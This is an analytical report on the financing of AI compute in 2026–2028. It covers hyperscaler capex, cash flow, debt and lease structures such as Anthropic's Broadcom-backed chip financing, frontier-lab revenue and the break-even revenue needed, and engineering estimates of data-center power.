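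The market research firm TrendForce forecasts over $1.5 trillion in capital spending by nine cloud companies in 2027, 60% more than the $957 billion it expects for 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* lists the nine as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026) reports a similar Morgan Stanley estimate of $1.64 trillion for eight companies, but the bank expects only 7% growth in 2028, to $1.76 trillion. If computing power per dollar kept improving 1.49-fold a year, purchases of computing power would grow 1.6-fold in 2028, well below the recent 2.5-fold, at about the time when Nesov expected spending to level off.

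However, analysts' forecasts for later years have been far too low. A Barron's analysis in Mint (2026) found that the consensus estimates of 2027 capex for five large companies had risen by an average of 183% since analysts first made them, compared with an average revision of 33% over the previous decade. A forecast of slow growth two years ahead is therefore weak evidence that growth will slow.

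### What the dollars buy

Some of this capex is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) puts the share tied directly to AI at about 75% for the five biggest US spenders. Part of the AI spending goes to data center leases and power contracts that will only be useful later (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026).

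Companies can also shift capex toward compute. About 75% of Microsoft's third-quarter capex went to short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Its chip purchases therefore grew faster than its total capex.

Rising prices can increase spending without adding compute. TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth in capital spending by the nine largest cloud providers from 50% to 60%, a difference of about $95 billion. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) gives the reasons: TrendForce expects servers to cost more, shortages are pushing up component prices, and some suppliers want prepayment to guarantee delivery. Higher prices buy no additional equipment, and prepayment only moves spending to an earlier date, so almost none of the $95 billion represents extra compute. Meta also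 raised its 2026 budget in April partly because of component prices, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026).

The compute a company buys equals its spending multiplied by price-performance, the compute it gets per dollar. More expensive components slow the growth of price-performance. If spending rises 60% and the same server costs 10% more than a year before, the company gets 45% more servers. The most conspicuous rise in component prices has been in memory.

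### Cash coming in and going out

Operating cash flow is the cash that a company's business generates, and free cash flow is what remains after capex. Both differ from profit, because a company pays for equipment at once but counts the cost against profit gradually, as depreciation. If it buys $60 billion of servers and depreciates them over six years, its cash falls by $60 billion immediately and its profit by $10 billion a year. Amazon could therefore report a third-quarter profit of $20.7 billion while its free cash flow over 12 months was minus $42.4 billion. Its capex over those months exceeded its operating cash flow, which IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026) puts at $168.3 billion.

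Epoch AI estimated when the combined cash capex of the five largest US spenders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would exceed their operating cash flow. It fitted exponential trends to their quarterly filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and cash capex about 70%, so capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at other dates moves the crossing to between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal swings delays it by about a quarter. The extrapolation does not account for the possibility that AI investment itself will raise cash flow.

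| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | When capex would overtake operating cash flow on Epoch's trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $77.3 billion | –$42.4 billion (over 12 months) | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | –$9.1 billion | first quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | –$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |

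Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. Meta's turned negative a year ahead of the trend. One quarter is weak evidence about a single company, since large server deliveries are irregular. But the four companies in the table together almost certainly spent more than their operations brought in, about when Epoch expected. Amazon's 12-month deficit grew by about $35 billion in three months, while the other three had a combined surplus of only $7 billion in the quarter.

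The figures aren't perfectly comparable. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes new finance leases, which work much like purchases on credit. The company spent $39 billion on property and equipment, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). Meta counts repayments on such leases as capex, according to TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026). Epoch's trends exclude new finance leases.

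If both of Epoch's trends continued, outside money would have to cover 28% of capex one year after capex overtakes operating cash flow, and 48% after two years. If investors refused to provide any, the companies would have to cut capex to their operating cash flow, and it could then grow only 23% a year. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, purchases of computing power would still grow 1.8-fold a year. Losing outside finance would therefore slow compute growth substantially but not come close to stopping it.

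Estimates of the coming funding gap differ. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend $1.16 trillion in 2027 and to fall short by $163 billion, or 14% of that spending, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a research firm's larger figure, a projection that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion "through 2028", about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. The period can hardly begin in 2026, because spending at the 2026 level would total $2.2 trillion over three years. The $600 billion makes more sense as the gap for 2027 and 2028 together, but that implies average capex of $900 billion a year, only 23% above 2026, which looks low beside the other forecasts. The projection is best read as an estimate that outside money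 might cover about a third of spending.

### Bonds, shares, leases and guarantees

The companies began raising that money before they strictly needed it. By June 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had already raised $255 billion from bonds and new shares, more than twice what they raised in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

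Bonds are the largest source. LaC News24 reports that the five issued $218 billion of highly rated bonds in the first nine months of 2026 and that Goldman Sachs expects them to add another $400 billion of debt in 2027. An ordinary corporate bond is a claim on the whole company, so bondholders lose money only if the whole company gets into serious trouble. If Alphabet's data centers earn less than expected, its advertising business still pays the interest, and shareholders absorb the loss through a lower share price. Bond financing would become scarce if interest rates rose sharply or rating agencies downgraded the companies, a concern that FactSet (2026) raises about the shift to outside financing. Oracle is the most exposed. The Decoder notes that it is the only one of the five without large cash reserves, and Tech Jacks Solutions, citing regulatory filings, put its free cash flow at minus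 $23.7 billion.

Companies never have to repay money they raise by selling new shares, so the buyers bear any loss directly. Alphabet raised about $85 billion this way in 2026. In October, Meta offered about $35 billion of common and convertible preferred shares, and it plans to sell up to $60 billion more from early 2027. When its share price falls, a company has to give up more ownership to raise the same amount, and existing shareholders may object. Alphabet's shares fell 12% the day after its third-quarter results. Meta can probably still sell its shares, but investors could quite suddenly stop buying them.

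Leases let companies spread the cost of computing capacity over time. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds, which are smaller companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that buy AI chips and rent them out. Microsoft's contract with Nebius alone is worth almost $20 billion. If demand is lower than expected, Microsoft still owes rent until the contract ends, and after that the neocloud and its lenders are left with aging chips. Neoclouds have weaker credit than their customers, so financial trouble may start with them. 聯合新聞網 reports that rising interest rates have already made investors fear that lenders will lend less.

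Private credit funds lend directly to borrowers instead of buying bonds on a public market. In AI they often lend to a company that exists only to own one set of chips or one data center and rent it out. If the renter stops paying, the lenders have no claim on the rest of its business and get only what the equipment sells for, unless someone has guaranteed the loan. A single large default, or a fast fall in the resale value of chips, could make these funds much more reluctant to lend.

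A chip supplier can help finance a customer by guaranteeing its debts or investing in it. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus is one example, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have said they might buy up to $5 billion of Meta's new shares. If demand for AI falls, a supplier has to honor its guarantees just as its own sales decline. Suppliers' willingness to provide this support depends on their shareholders, and Nvidia's have already objected to the Ohio guarantee.

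A company that lost one of these sources of finance might lose the others too, because poor sales of AI products would lower share prices, reduce the value of used chips and weaken suppliers all at once. Bonds issued by companies with large profits outside AI would probably remain available longest.

### How Anthropic financed more than a gigawatt

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a good test of how far investors will fund AI infrastructure ahead of revenue. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion infrastructure program when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Campbell Hutcheson, traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program. Investors committed much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged, so they were lending more on expected growth than on results.

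The program's chips and buildings were financed separately. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion for the chips, more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. The borrower, AI XPV Platform, is a special purpose vehicle, a company created for one transaction. It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt, and the racks serve as collateral. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they never have much money lent against equipment that hasn't been delivered.

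Broadcom, which profits from the sale of TPU systems, supports most of the debt. It lends nothing itself. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it then covers what the supported lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The debt has three parts:

| Part | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes |
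| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

The A1 and A2 lenders are repaid before the B lenders. If Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $14 billion, that money would go to the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom would pay them the $16 billion they were still owed, and the B lenders would lose everything. The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders because they lack Broadcom's support and are repaid last. Epoch AI therefore treats the difference as an upper bound on what the support is worth.

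Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% interest would take roughly $8 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's annualized revenue when it announced the program. By May 2026 its annualized revenue exceeded $47 billion, so the same payments would have been less than a fifth of it.

The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion before construction to build data centers with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. They rent the finished buildings to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to complete the buildings, and Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease with two five-year extension options. Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease, or make a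 termination payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The Lake Mariner lenders still charge 7.75% interest, probably because construction could run late and Google's support is limited.

Working with several developers also saved time, because each already controlled a site with permits and a power connection, and the projects could proceed in parallel. In effect, Anthropic promised future payments in return for the use of other companies' money, land and credit.

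Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors lent on this scale to Anthropic when it was much smaller, and the leading developers' revenue has since grown enough to support larger commitments. Some investors also lent without Broadcom's support. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the deal as the first in a platform meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. If Anthropic pays on time, later deals should become easier and cheaper.

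The conclusion seems right for 2026 and perhaps 2027, but less convincing for 2028. Only 13% of the chip debt was unsupported, so the case is mostly evidence that investors will lend against Broadcom's credit. If 20 gigawatts needed guarantees on the same terms, the total would approach $600 billion. Repayments would reduce the earlier guarantees before the later ones began, but the remaining liability would still be enormous for one company. Google, which supports the rents, now spends more cash than it generates. Larger deals will need either more guarantors or lenders willing to rely on the AI developers' own credit.

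### Is capital already the bottleneck?

A sponsored article on the news site The Information calls capital, not compute, the main bottleneck in the AI build-out. It draws on a discussion with executives of three neoclouds, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, all of which need to borrow heavily. Lenders worry that chips lose their value within about six years and that neoclouds depend on a handful of customers. The executives consider both worries exaggerated. They say that old chips still earn good returns and that Lambda has more than 10,000 cloud customers.

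Their own remarks don't fit the headline well, though. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said capital markets will always finance construction for customers with strong credit ratings. Nebius could borrow on Meta's credit because Meta had promised to buy any capacity that Nebius did not sell to others. Lambda's finance chief thought the difficulty could be less capital than "choreography", since customers want chips now and data centers take years to build.

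The two views mostly describe different borrowers. A neocloud without a customer with a high credit rating may well run out of money before it runs out of chips to buy. But a leading developer can still borrow if a supplier is willing to guarantee its debts, and frontier training depends on such developers. Microsoft's late deliveries also support this reading, because Microsoft was ready to spend the money but had to wait for capacity.

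### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. In February its annualized revenue was about half that. OpenAI was therefore relying on rapid revenue growth and on investors to cover the difference, as well as salaries and other expenses.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. Anthropic's quadruples, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If OpenAI's spending kept tripling, it would reach $150 billion in 2027 and $450 billion in 2028, more than the four largest hyperscalers' combined capex in 2025. If OpenAI's revenue in 2027 were $100 billion (an illustrative figure, not the company's forecast), it would burn at least $50 billion that year. Investors might provide that once or twice, but their enthusiasm varies. In April 2026, Axios reported weaker demand for OpenAI's shares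 and linked this to the company's heavy spending on compute.

OpenAI rents most of its compute, so the chips appear as capex in the accounts of Oracle and other owners. Adding developers' compute bills to hyperscaler capex would therefore count many chips twice. Spending commitments overlap too, because what one company has promised to spend is often revenue that another expects. Meta has promised about $825 billion of future spending, while Alphabet reported over $460 billion of unfilled orders in April. If OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay, the data center owners would still have to service the debt they took on to build them.

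### How many doublings remain

Funding for AI ultimately depends on how much of the economy's output people are willing to put into it. Epoch AI estimates AI capex at nearly $1 trillion a year, which is almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US output, according to a summary by Clawdbytes (2026). The table starts from $1 trillion in 2026 and takes annual output as $120 trillion for the world and $32 trillion for the United States. It ignores economic growth, which would add little over so few years. The 1.7-fold yearly growth rate is the recent trend in hyperscaler spending, and the 2.7-fold rate is how fast spending would have to grow for purchases of computing power to quadruple each year.

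| Ceiling on yearly AI capex | Amount | Doublings left | Years at 1.7-fold growth | Years at 2.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of US output | $1.6 trillion | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2% of world output | $2.4 trillion | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 10% of US output | $3.2 trillion | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 5% of world output | $6 trillion | 2.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 10% of world output | $12 trillion | 3.6 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

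Morgan Stanley's forecast for AI spending in 2027 already equals 5% of US output, although some of that money will go to data centers elsewhere. Investment of every kind, including housing, roads and factories, makes up roughly a quarter of world output. At 5% of world output, AI would account for about a fifth of all investment, which is hard to imagine unless AI had already begun to enlarge the economy. The recent spending trend could continue into 2028 under a ceiling of 2% of world output, and into 2030 under a ceiling of 5%. If spending reached the 5% ceiling in 2030 and computing power per dollar kept growing 49% a year, the computing power bought that year would be about 30 times the amount bought in 2026.

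## Revenue data: what AI must earn to keep investment growing

AI capex can keep rising toward those ceilings only while investors expect customers to eventually pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to receive most of the money spent on frontier models, so their revenue is the most direct test of that expectation.

### What the two companies earn

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI is still private, but its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*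 (2026) cites unnamed people who put the run rate at the same level two months later, nearly 20% below OpenAI's target. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also relies on an unnamed person for its third-quarter figure.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Amount | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May | $47 billion run rate | company statement |
| Anthropic | end of July | $65 billion run rate | press report |
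| Anthropic | third quarter | $17 billion revenue ($68 billion a year) | regulatory filing |
| OpenAI | third quarter | $10 billion revenue ($40 billion a year) | unnamed source |
| OpenAI | end of September | close to $50 billion run rate | finance chief |
| OpenAI | end of November | $50 billion run rate | unnamed sources |

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an August analysis for Epoch AI, adds the two companies' run rates together. The total rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Few technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue ever double it in a year.

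You and Bye suggest that this growth may come in spurts. ChatGPT and GPT-4 took OpenAI from $28 million of revenue in 2022 to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, and then its growth slowed to threefold. Coding agents seem to have crossed a similar threshold in late 2025, but sales could level off again once most programmers use them. Further growth would then depend on better models opening up new kinds of work. Growth already showed signs of slowing in 2026. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third, and OpenAI's stopped growing in October and November.

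### How the figures can mislead

A run rate projects a year's revenue from a short period's sales. According to a leaked description quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, then adds monthly subscription revenue times 12. If a customer spends an extra $100 million in one month to rewrite its old software, the run rate rises by $1.3 billion, even if the customer never does it again. OpenAI similarly combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that other companies may project a year's revenue from a single day's sales.

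Anthropic's filed second-quarter revenue comes to $46 billion a year, close to the $47 billion run rate that it announced in May, according to Willison. Its third-quarter revenue matches the July report about as closely. But a company growing this fast will always have earned far less over the past year than its current run rate. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, having earned $4.6 billion during the year.

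In *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, Blake (2026) mentions an earlier OpenAI revenue run rate of about $70 billion and attributes the drop to $50 billion partly to different accounting. If OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, the $70 billion figure was probably never comparable with the others. Accounting also distorts comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20 (a made-up share), Anthropic records $100 in revenue and OpenAI records $80.

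A larger problem is that adding up sales across the industry counts some of the same money more than once. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic and also resell its models. Suppose a bank pays a software company $100 for a coding tool. The software company pays a cloud provider $60 for Claude, the cloud provider passes $50 to Anthropic, and Anthropic pays the cloud provider $30 for computing power. The three companies' AI sales add up to $240, but only the bank's $100 came from outside the industry.

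Investment can also return to the investor as revenue. Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In the long run, only final customers' spending can pay for data centers. The research group Exponential View, which tried to remove double counting, estimated the generative AI industry's revenue at $175 billion a year in June 2026 and approaching $200 billion by August.

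### The break-even sum

How much would customers have to spend each year to pay for the equipment that the industry buys in one year? Take capex of $1 trillion. Its owners need to recover that money, with a return, before the chips wear out or become obsolete. The even yearly payment that achieves this is

payment = capex × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*L*))

where *r* is the required yearly return and *L* the life of the equipment in years. At a 10% return over five years, the payment is $264 billion. Epoch AI estimates running costs of $0.9 billion a year for a one-gigawatt site that costs $38 billion, which adds another $24 billion. The computing power therefore has to bring in $288 billion a year.

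AI companies also have to pay staff, marketing and other costs. In this calculation, gross margin means the share of revenue left after all compute costs, including training, which companies usually leave out of the figure they report. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That left a margin of 45%. In the third quarter, compute took a little under 60%, other costs took about 45%, and Anthropic made a small operating loss. A margin of 45% is thus roughly what a company like Anthropic needs to break even:

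revenue needed = $288 billion / (1 − 0.45) = $523 billion a year

| Assumption changed | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| None (five years, 10% return, 45% margin) | $523 billion |
| Chips last four years | $617 billion |
| Chips last six years | $461 billion |
| Required return of 5% | $463 billion |
| Required return of 15% | $585 billion |
| Gross margin of 30% | $411 billion |
| Gross margin of 60% | $719 billion |
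| Six years, 5% return, 30% margin | $315 billion |
| Four years, 15% return, 60% margin | $935 billion |

A higher margin raises the revenue needed because less of each dollar goes to the owners of the chips. The revenue needed is also proportional to capex, so $750 billion of capex would require about $390 billion of revenue a year.

Buildings and power equipment outlast chips. If they make up 40% of the capex and last 15 years, the figure in the first row falls to about $430 billion. But a chip's rent normally declines as newer chips arrive. If rents fell 20% a year, the equipment would have to support about $730 billion of revenue in its first year to break even over its life.

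Observed revenue of nearly $200 billion is well under half of $523 billion, and it also has to pay for equipment bought before 2026. But some of the return never appears as AI sales. Meta can use its chips to choose advertisements, and Google can use its chips to improve search. Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers, including those inside Google and Meta, together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Generative AI sales therefore understate what AI chips as a whole earn, though nobody outside these companies can say by how much.

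The growth rate of revenue matters more than any assumption in the table. If revenue kept tripling annually, it would rise from $200 billion to $523 billion in under a year. At 50% annual growth, the same rise would take 2.4 years, almost half the life of the chips.

Investors would also need revenue to keep growing. If capex rose 1.7-fold a year from $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach $2.9 trillion in 2028. If earlier capex had grown at the same rate, the equipment bought in the five years to 2028 would require about $3.4 trillion of revenue a year. To earn that by 2029, the industry would have to grow sales about 2.6-fold a year for three years, and several companies would have to meet Nesov's condition of a trillion dollars each.

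### Can revenue grow that fast?

Customers wanted more AI in 2026 than the industry could supply. Axios reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve them was growing three- to fourfold. The rise in chip rental prices early in the year is consistent with a shortage. While shortages last, a company that installs more chips can expect to sell what they produce.

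But demand at a price below cost is poor evidence that an investment will pay. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). It spent about $2 for every dollar it earned, and customers would presumably have bought less at double the price. Token counts also exaggerate demand. Gundlach and colleagues' low estimate is that the price of a given capability falls fivefold in a year. At that rate, customers can buy ten times as many tokens for twice the money. Revenue has grown faster than that mainly because customers have kept moving to better models and giving them more work.

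Anthropic is a stronger case, since it roughly covered its operating costs in the second and third quarters. The number of customers who had paid it at least $100,000 over 12 months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers as a group spent about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier.

These customers are still a small part of the economy. About 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it. Five customers supplied roughly 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). Anthropic has not named them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use Claude themselves or resell it. Slow adoption elsewhere leaves plenty of room for growth, and the retention figure shows how quickly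 a firm's spending can rise once the firm finds a use for AI. But the same customers can cut back just as quickly, because most pay by usage and many have no long-term contract.

One reason growing AI companies lose money is that they pay today for the research and training that will produce next year's models. If demand held up, they could quickly improve their results by moving chips from research to serving customers. That option may reassure investors, but using it would still slow the growth of training compute.

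Competition also limits what developers can charge. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, Google's Neon model is gaining users, and Amazon released an open model, Ergo, in December. Open models let any cloud company serve customers without paying the developer. They threaten chip owners less, because they also need chips to run. Competition may therefore reduce budgets for new training runs well before it hurts data centers.

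OpenAI's autumn sales show how much revenue depends on new models. Its revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, and users liked GPT-6 when it launched in September, but growth stopped after the poor reception of GPT-6.2. If sales respond this strongly to a single release, a slowdown in capabilities would soon undermine the case for more capex. But customers may have moved to competitors, in which case total customer spending on AI kept rising. Two bad months at one company are too little evidence to tell, and Anthropic's fourth-quarter results will be more informative.

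Revenue looks likely to catch up with 2026 capex, perhaps in 2027 or 2028, even if its growth slows considerably. Keeping up with capex through 2028 would be much harder if capex stays on trend. Anthropic's investors don't necessarily expect revenue to grow fast enough for that. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculated that the company's pre-IPO valuation of $965 billion required gross margins of 40–50% and revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. Revenue would have to grow only 50–60% a year from its third-quarter level to reach that range.

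### Inferring revenue from investment

One paper reasons backward, from what companies invest to what they must expect to earn. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, working paper 35290 of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), assume that companies keep buying equipment until the last dollar of it just breaks even. At that point, its yearly earnings equal the user cost of capital, the required return plus depreciation. Without the chance of further productivity jumps, their condition is

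α × (*z* / *K*)^(1−α) = *r* + δ

Here *z* is productivity in the AI sector, *K* its capital stock, α a constant that measures capital's share of income, *r* the required return and δ the rate of depreciation. If the right side stays the same, the ratio of *z* to *K* must too. Companies that want 2.7 times as much capital must therefore believe that productivity has risen 2.7-fold. This comparison does not require knowing *r*, which nobody can observe directly.

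The figure of 2.7 is their estimate, based on the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022 and which they project will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027. A gain of that size would add about 5 percentage points to US economic growth between now and 2030. They then assume a 50% chance of another such jump in each of two years, which gives scenarios of up to 58 percentage points, with AI making up between 8% and 39% of the economy. For comparison, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

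The calculation is useful for inferring companies' beliefs from their capex. Those beliefs are some evidence, because the companies can see their own order books and are risking their own money. But the calculation assumes that the investment breaks even, so its result can't be used as evidence that it will. Companies might also invest for reasons outside the model, such as fear of falling behind a rival. The same reasoning applied to telecom networks in 1999 would have implied a large rise in that industry's productivity, just before many of its companies went bankrupt.

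### Railways, telecoms and data centers

Wachter and Wachter put AI capital spending at 2.4% of US output in 2026, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecoms in the late 1990s. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's size, because the five companies included also build outside the United States and buy things other than AI equipment. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was much larger relative to the British economy.

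| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, late 1990s | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment | about 7% of national income at the peak | about 1.5% of US output at the peak | 2.4% of US output |
| Main financing | shares that investors paid for in installments | bonds, bank loans and credit from equipment makers | cash from other businesses, and increasingly bonds and shares |
| Capacity after the fall | companies abandoned about a third of the planned lines, and trains ran on the rest for generations | much of the fiber lay unused for years, until new owners bought it cheaply | chips become obsolete in about four to six years |

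Railway shareholders had to keep paying installments on their shares even as the price fell, so building continued for several years after the peak. Telecom companies depended on new loans, and their capital spending fell by roughly half between 2000 and 2003. AI combines features of both. Hyperscalers can finance much of their construction from their own earnings, while neoclouds and AI developers rely on outside funding, sometimes from their own suppliers, as telecom companies did.

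The biggest difference from the telecom boom is how long the equipment lasts. Fiber laid in 1999 could still carry the internet traffic of 2009, but an AI chip left idle for five years loses nearly all its value. Although buildings and grid connections would remain useful, investors who paid for the chips could not wait for demand to catch up.

### What a shortfall would do to existing compute

News of OpenAI's stalled sales offered a small-scale example of how financial markets might react to weak AI revenue. The next day, shares in CoreWeave, a neocloud, fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%, although a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive also weighed on the market. OpenAI had already reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it sought.

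A longer shortfall would make it harder for AI companies to pay for the computing power they have contracted to buy. OpenAI has promised about $750 billion for computing power by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualized revenue. Anthropic's commitments total $895 billion, mostly over about a decade. Starting in 2027, it can leave one deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, but it has to pay for much of the other capacity whether or not it uses it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much.

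The chips would mostly keep running, because their owners have already paid for them. In the break-even figures above, running costs are only about 8% of what computing power must earn, so an owner is better off renting out a chip at a tenth of the intended price than switching it off. Low rents would help any developer that still had cash. Developers could also use spare serving chips for training. If a fifth of OpenAI's serving chips became idle, it could enlarge its final training runs by at least 40%, assuming its 2025 split between serving and research.

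The total stock of computing power would keep growing, but more slowly. With purchases of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year and chips lasting five years, about 60% of the capacity in service is less than a year old, so retirements would remove little at first. If spending on chips halved, as telecom investment did, and then stayed flat while price-performance improved 1.49-fold a year, the stock would still grow about 1.4-fold a year for the next five years.

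## Engineering estimates of electric power

A company that can pay for a training system still has to find electricity for it. Its power needs are fairly easy to estimate, because chips have known power ratings and cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. It is harder to estimate how much power the company can get, which depends on power plants, transmission lines, regulators and local residents.

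### From chips to gigawatts

An estimate starts with the rated power of one chip and adds the equipment around it. Processors, memory and network links inside a server bring the total to 1.53 times what the AI chips draw, on Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's GB200 systems. Switches and management machines multiply that by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by about 1.4 at full load:

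site power = number of chips × power per chip × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4

The three factors multiply to 2.44, so the AI chips use about 40% of the site's power. Without the factor of 1.4, the formula gives IT power, the power of the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.2 instead of 1.4 for hyperscalers, whose buildings tend to be more efficient.

Abilene is a good test of the formula. S&P Global says Nvidia's newer Rubin chip draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, roughly double the draw of a Blackwell chip, which suggests that each of Abilene's roughly 408,000 Blackwell chips draws a little under 1.2 kilowatts. At 1.2 kilowatts each, the chips need 490 megawatts, the computing equipment 850 and the whole site 1,200. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 824 megawatts of IT power, and Epoch's preferred estimate of 147 megawatts per building comes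 to 1,176 for all eight. These figures are close to the formula's but not fully independent of it, because some of Epoch's evidence for the site uses the same chip arithmetic. Estimates from Epoch's six sources range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

For most sites, nobody outside the company knows the number of chips, so Epoch counts cooling units and fans in satellite images and infers how much heat they can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, Epoch at first got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it had misidentified the type of cooling. It now expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

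These figures are capacities, and actual consumption is lower. Experts told Epoch AI that ordinary data centers use 40–50% of their rated capacity on average, and Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, reported 60%. But a utility has to be able to supply peak demand, so it must reserve a data center's full connection capacity even if the data center uses only half of it on average.

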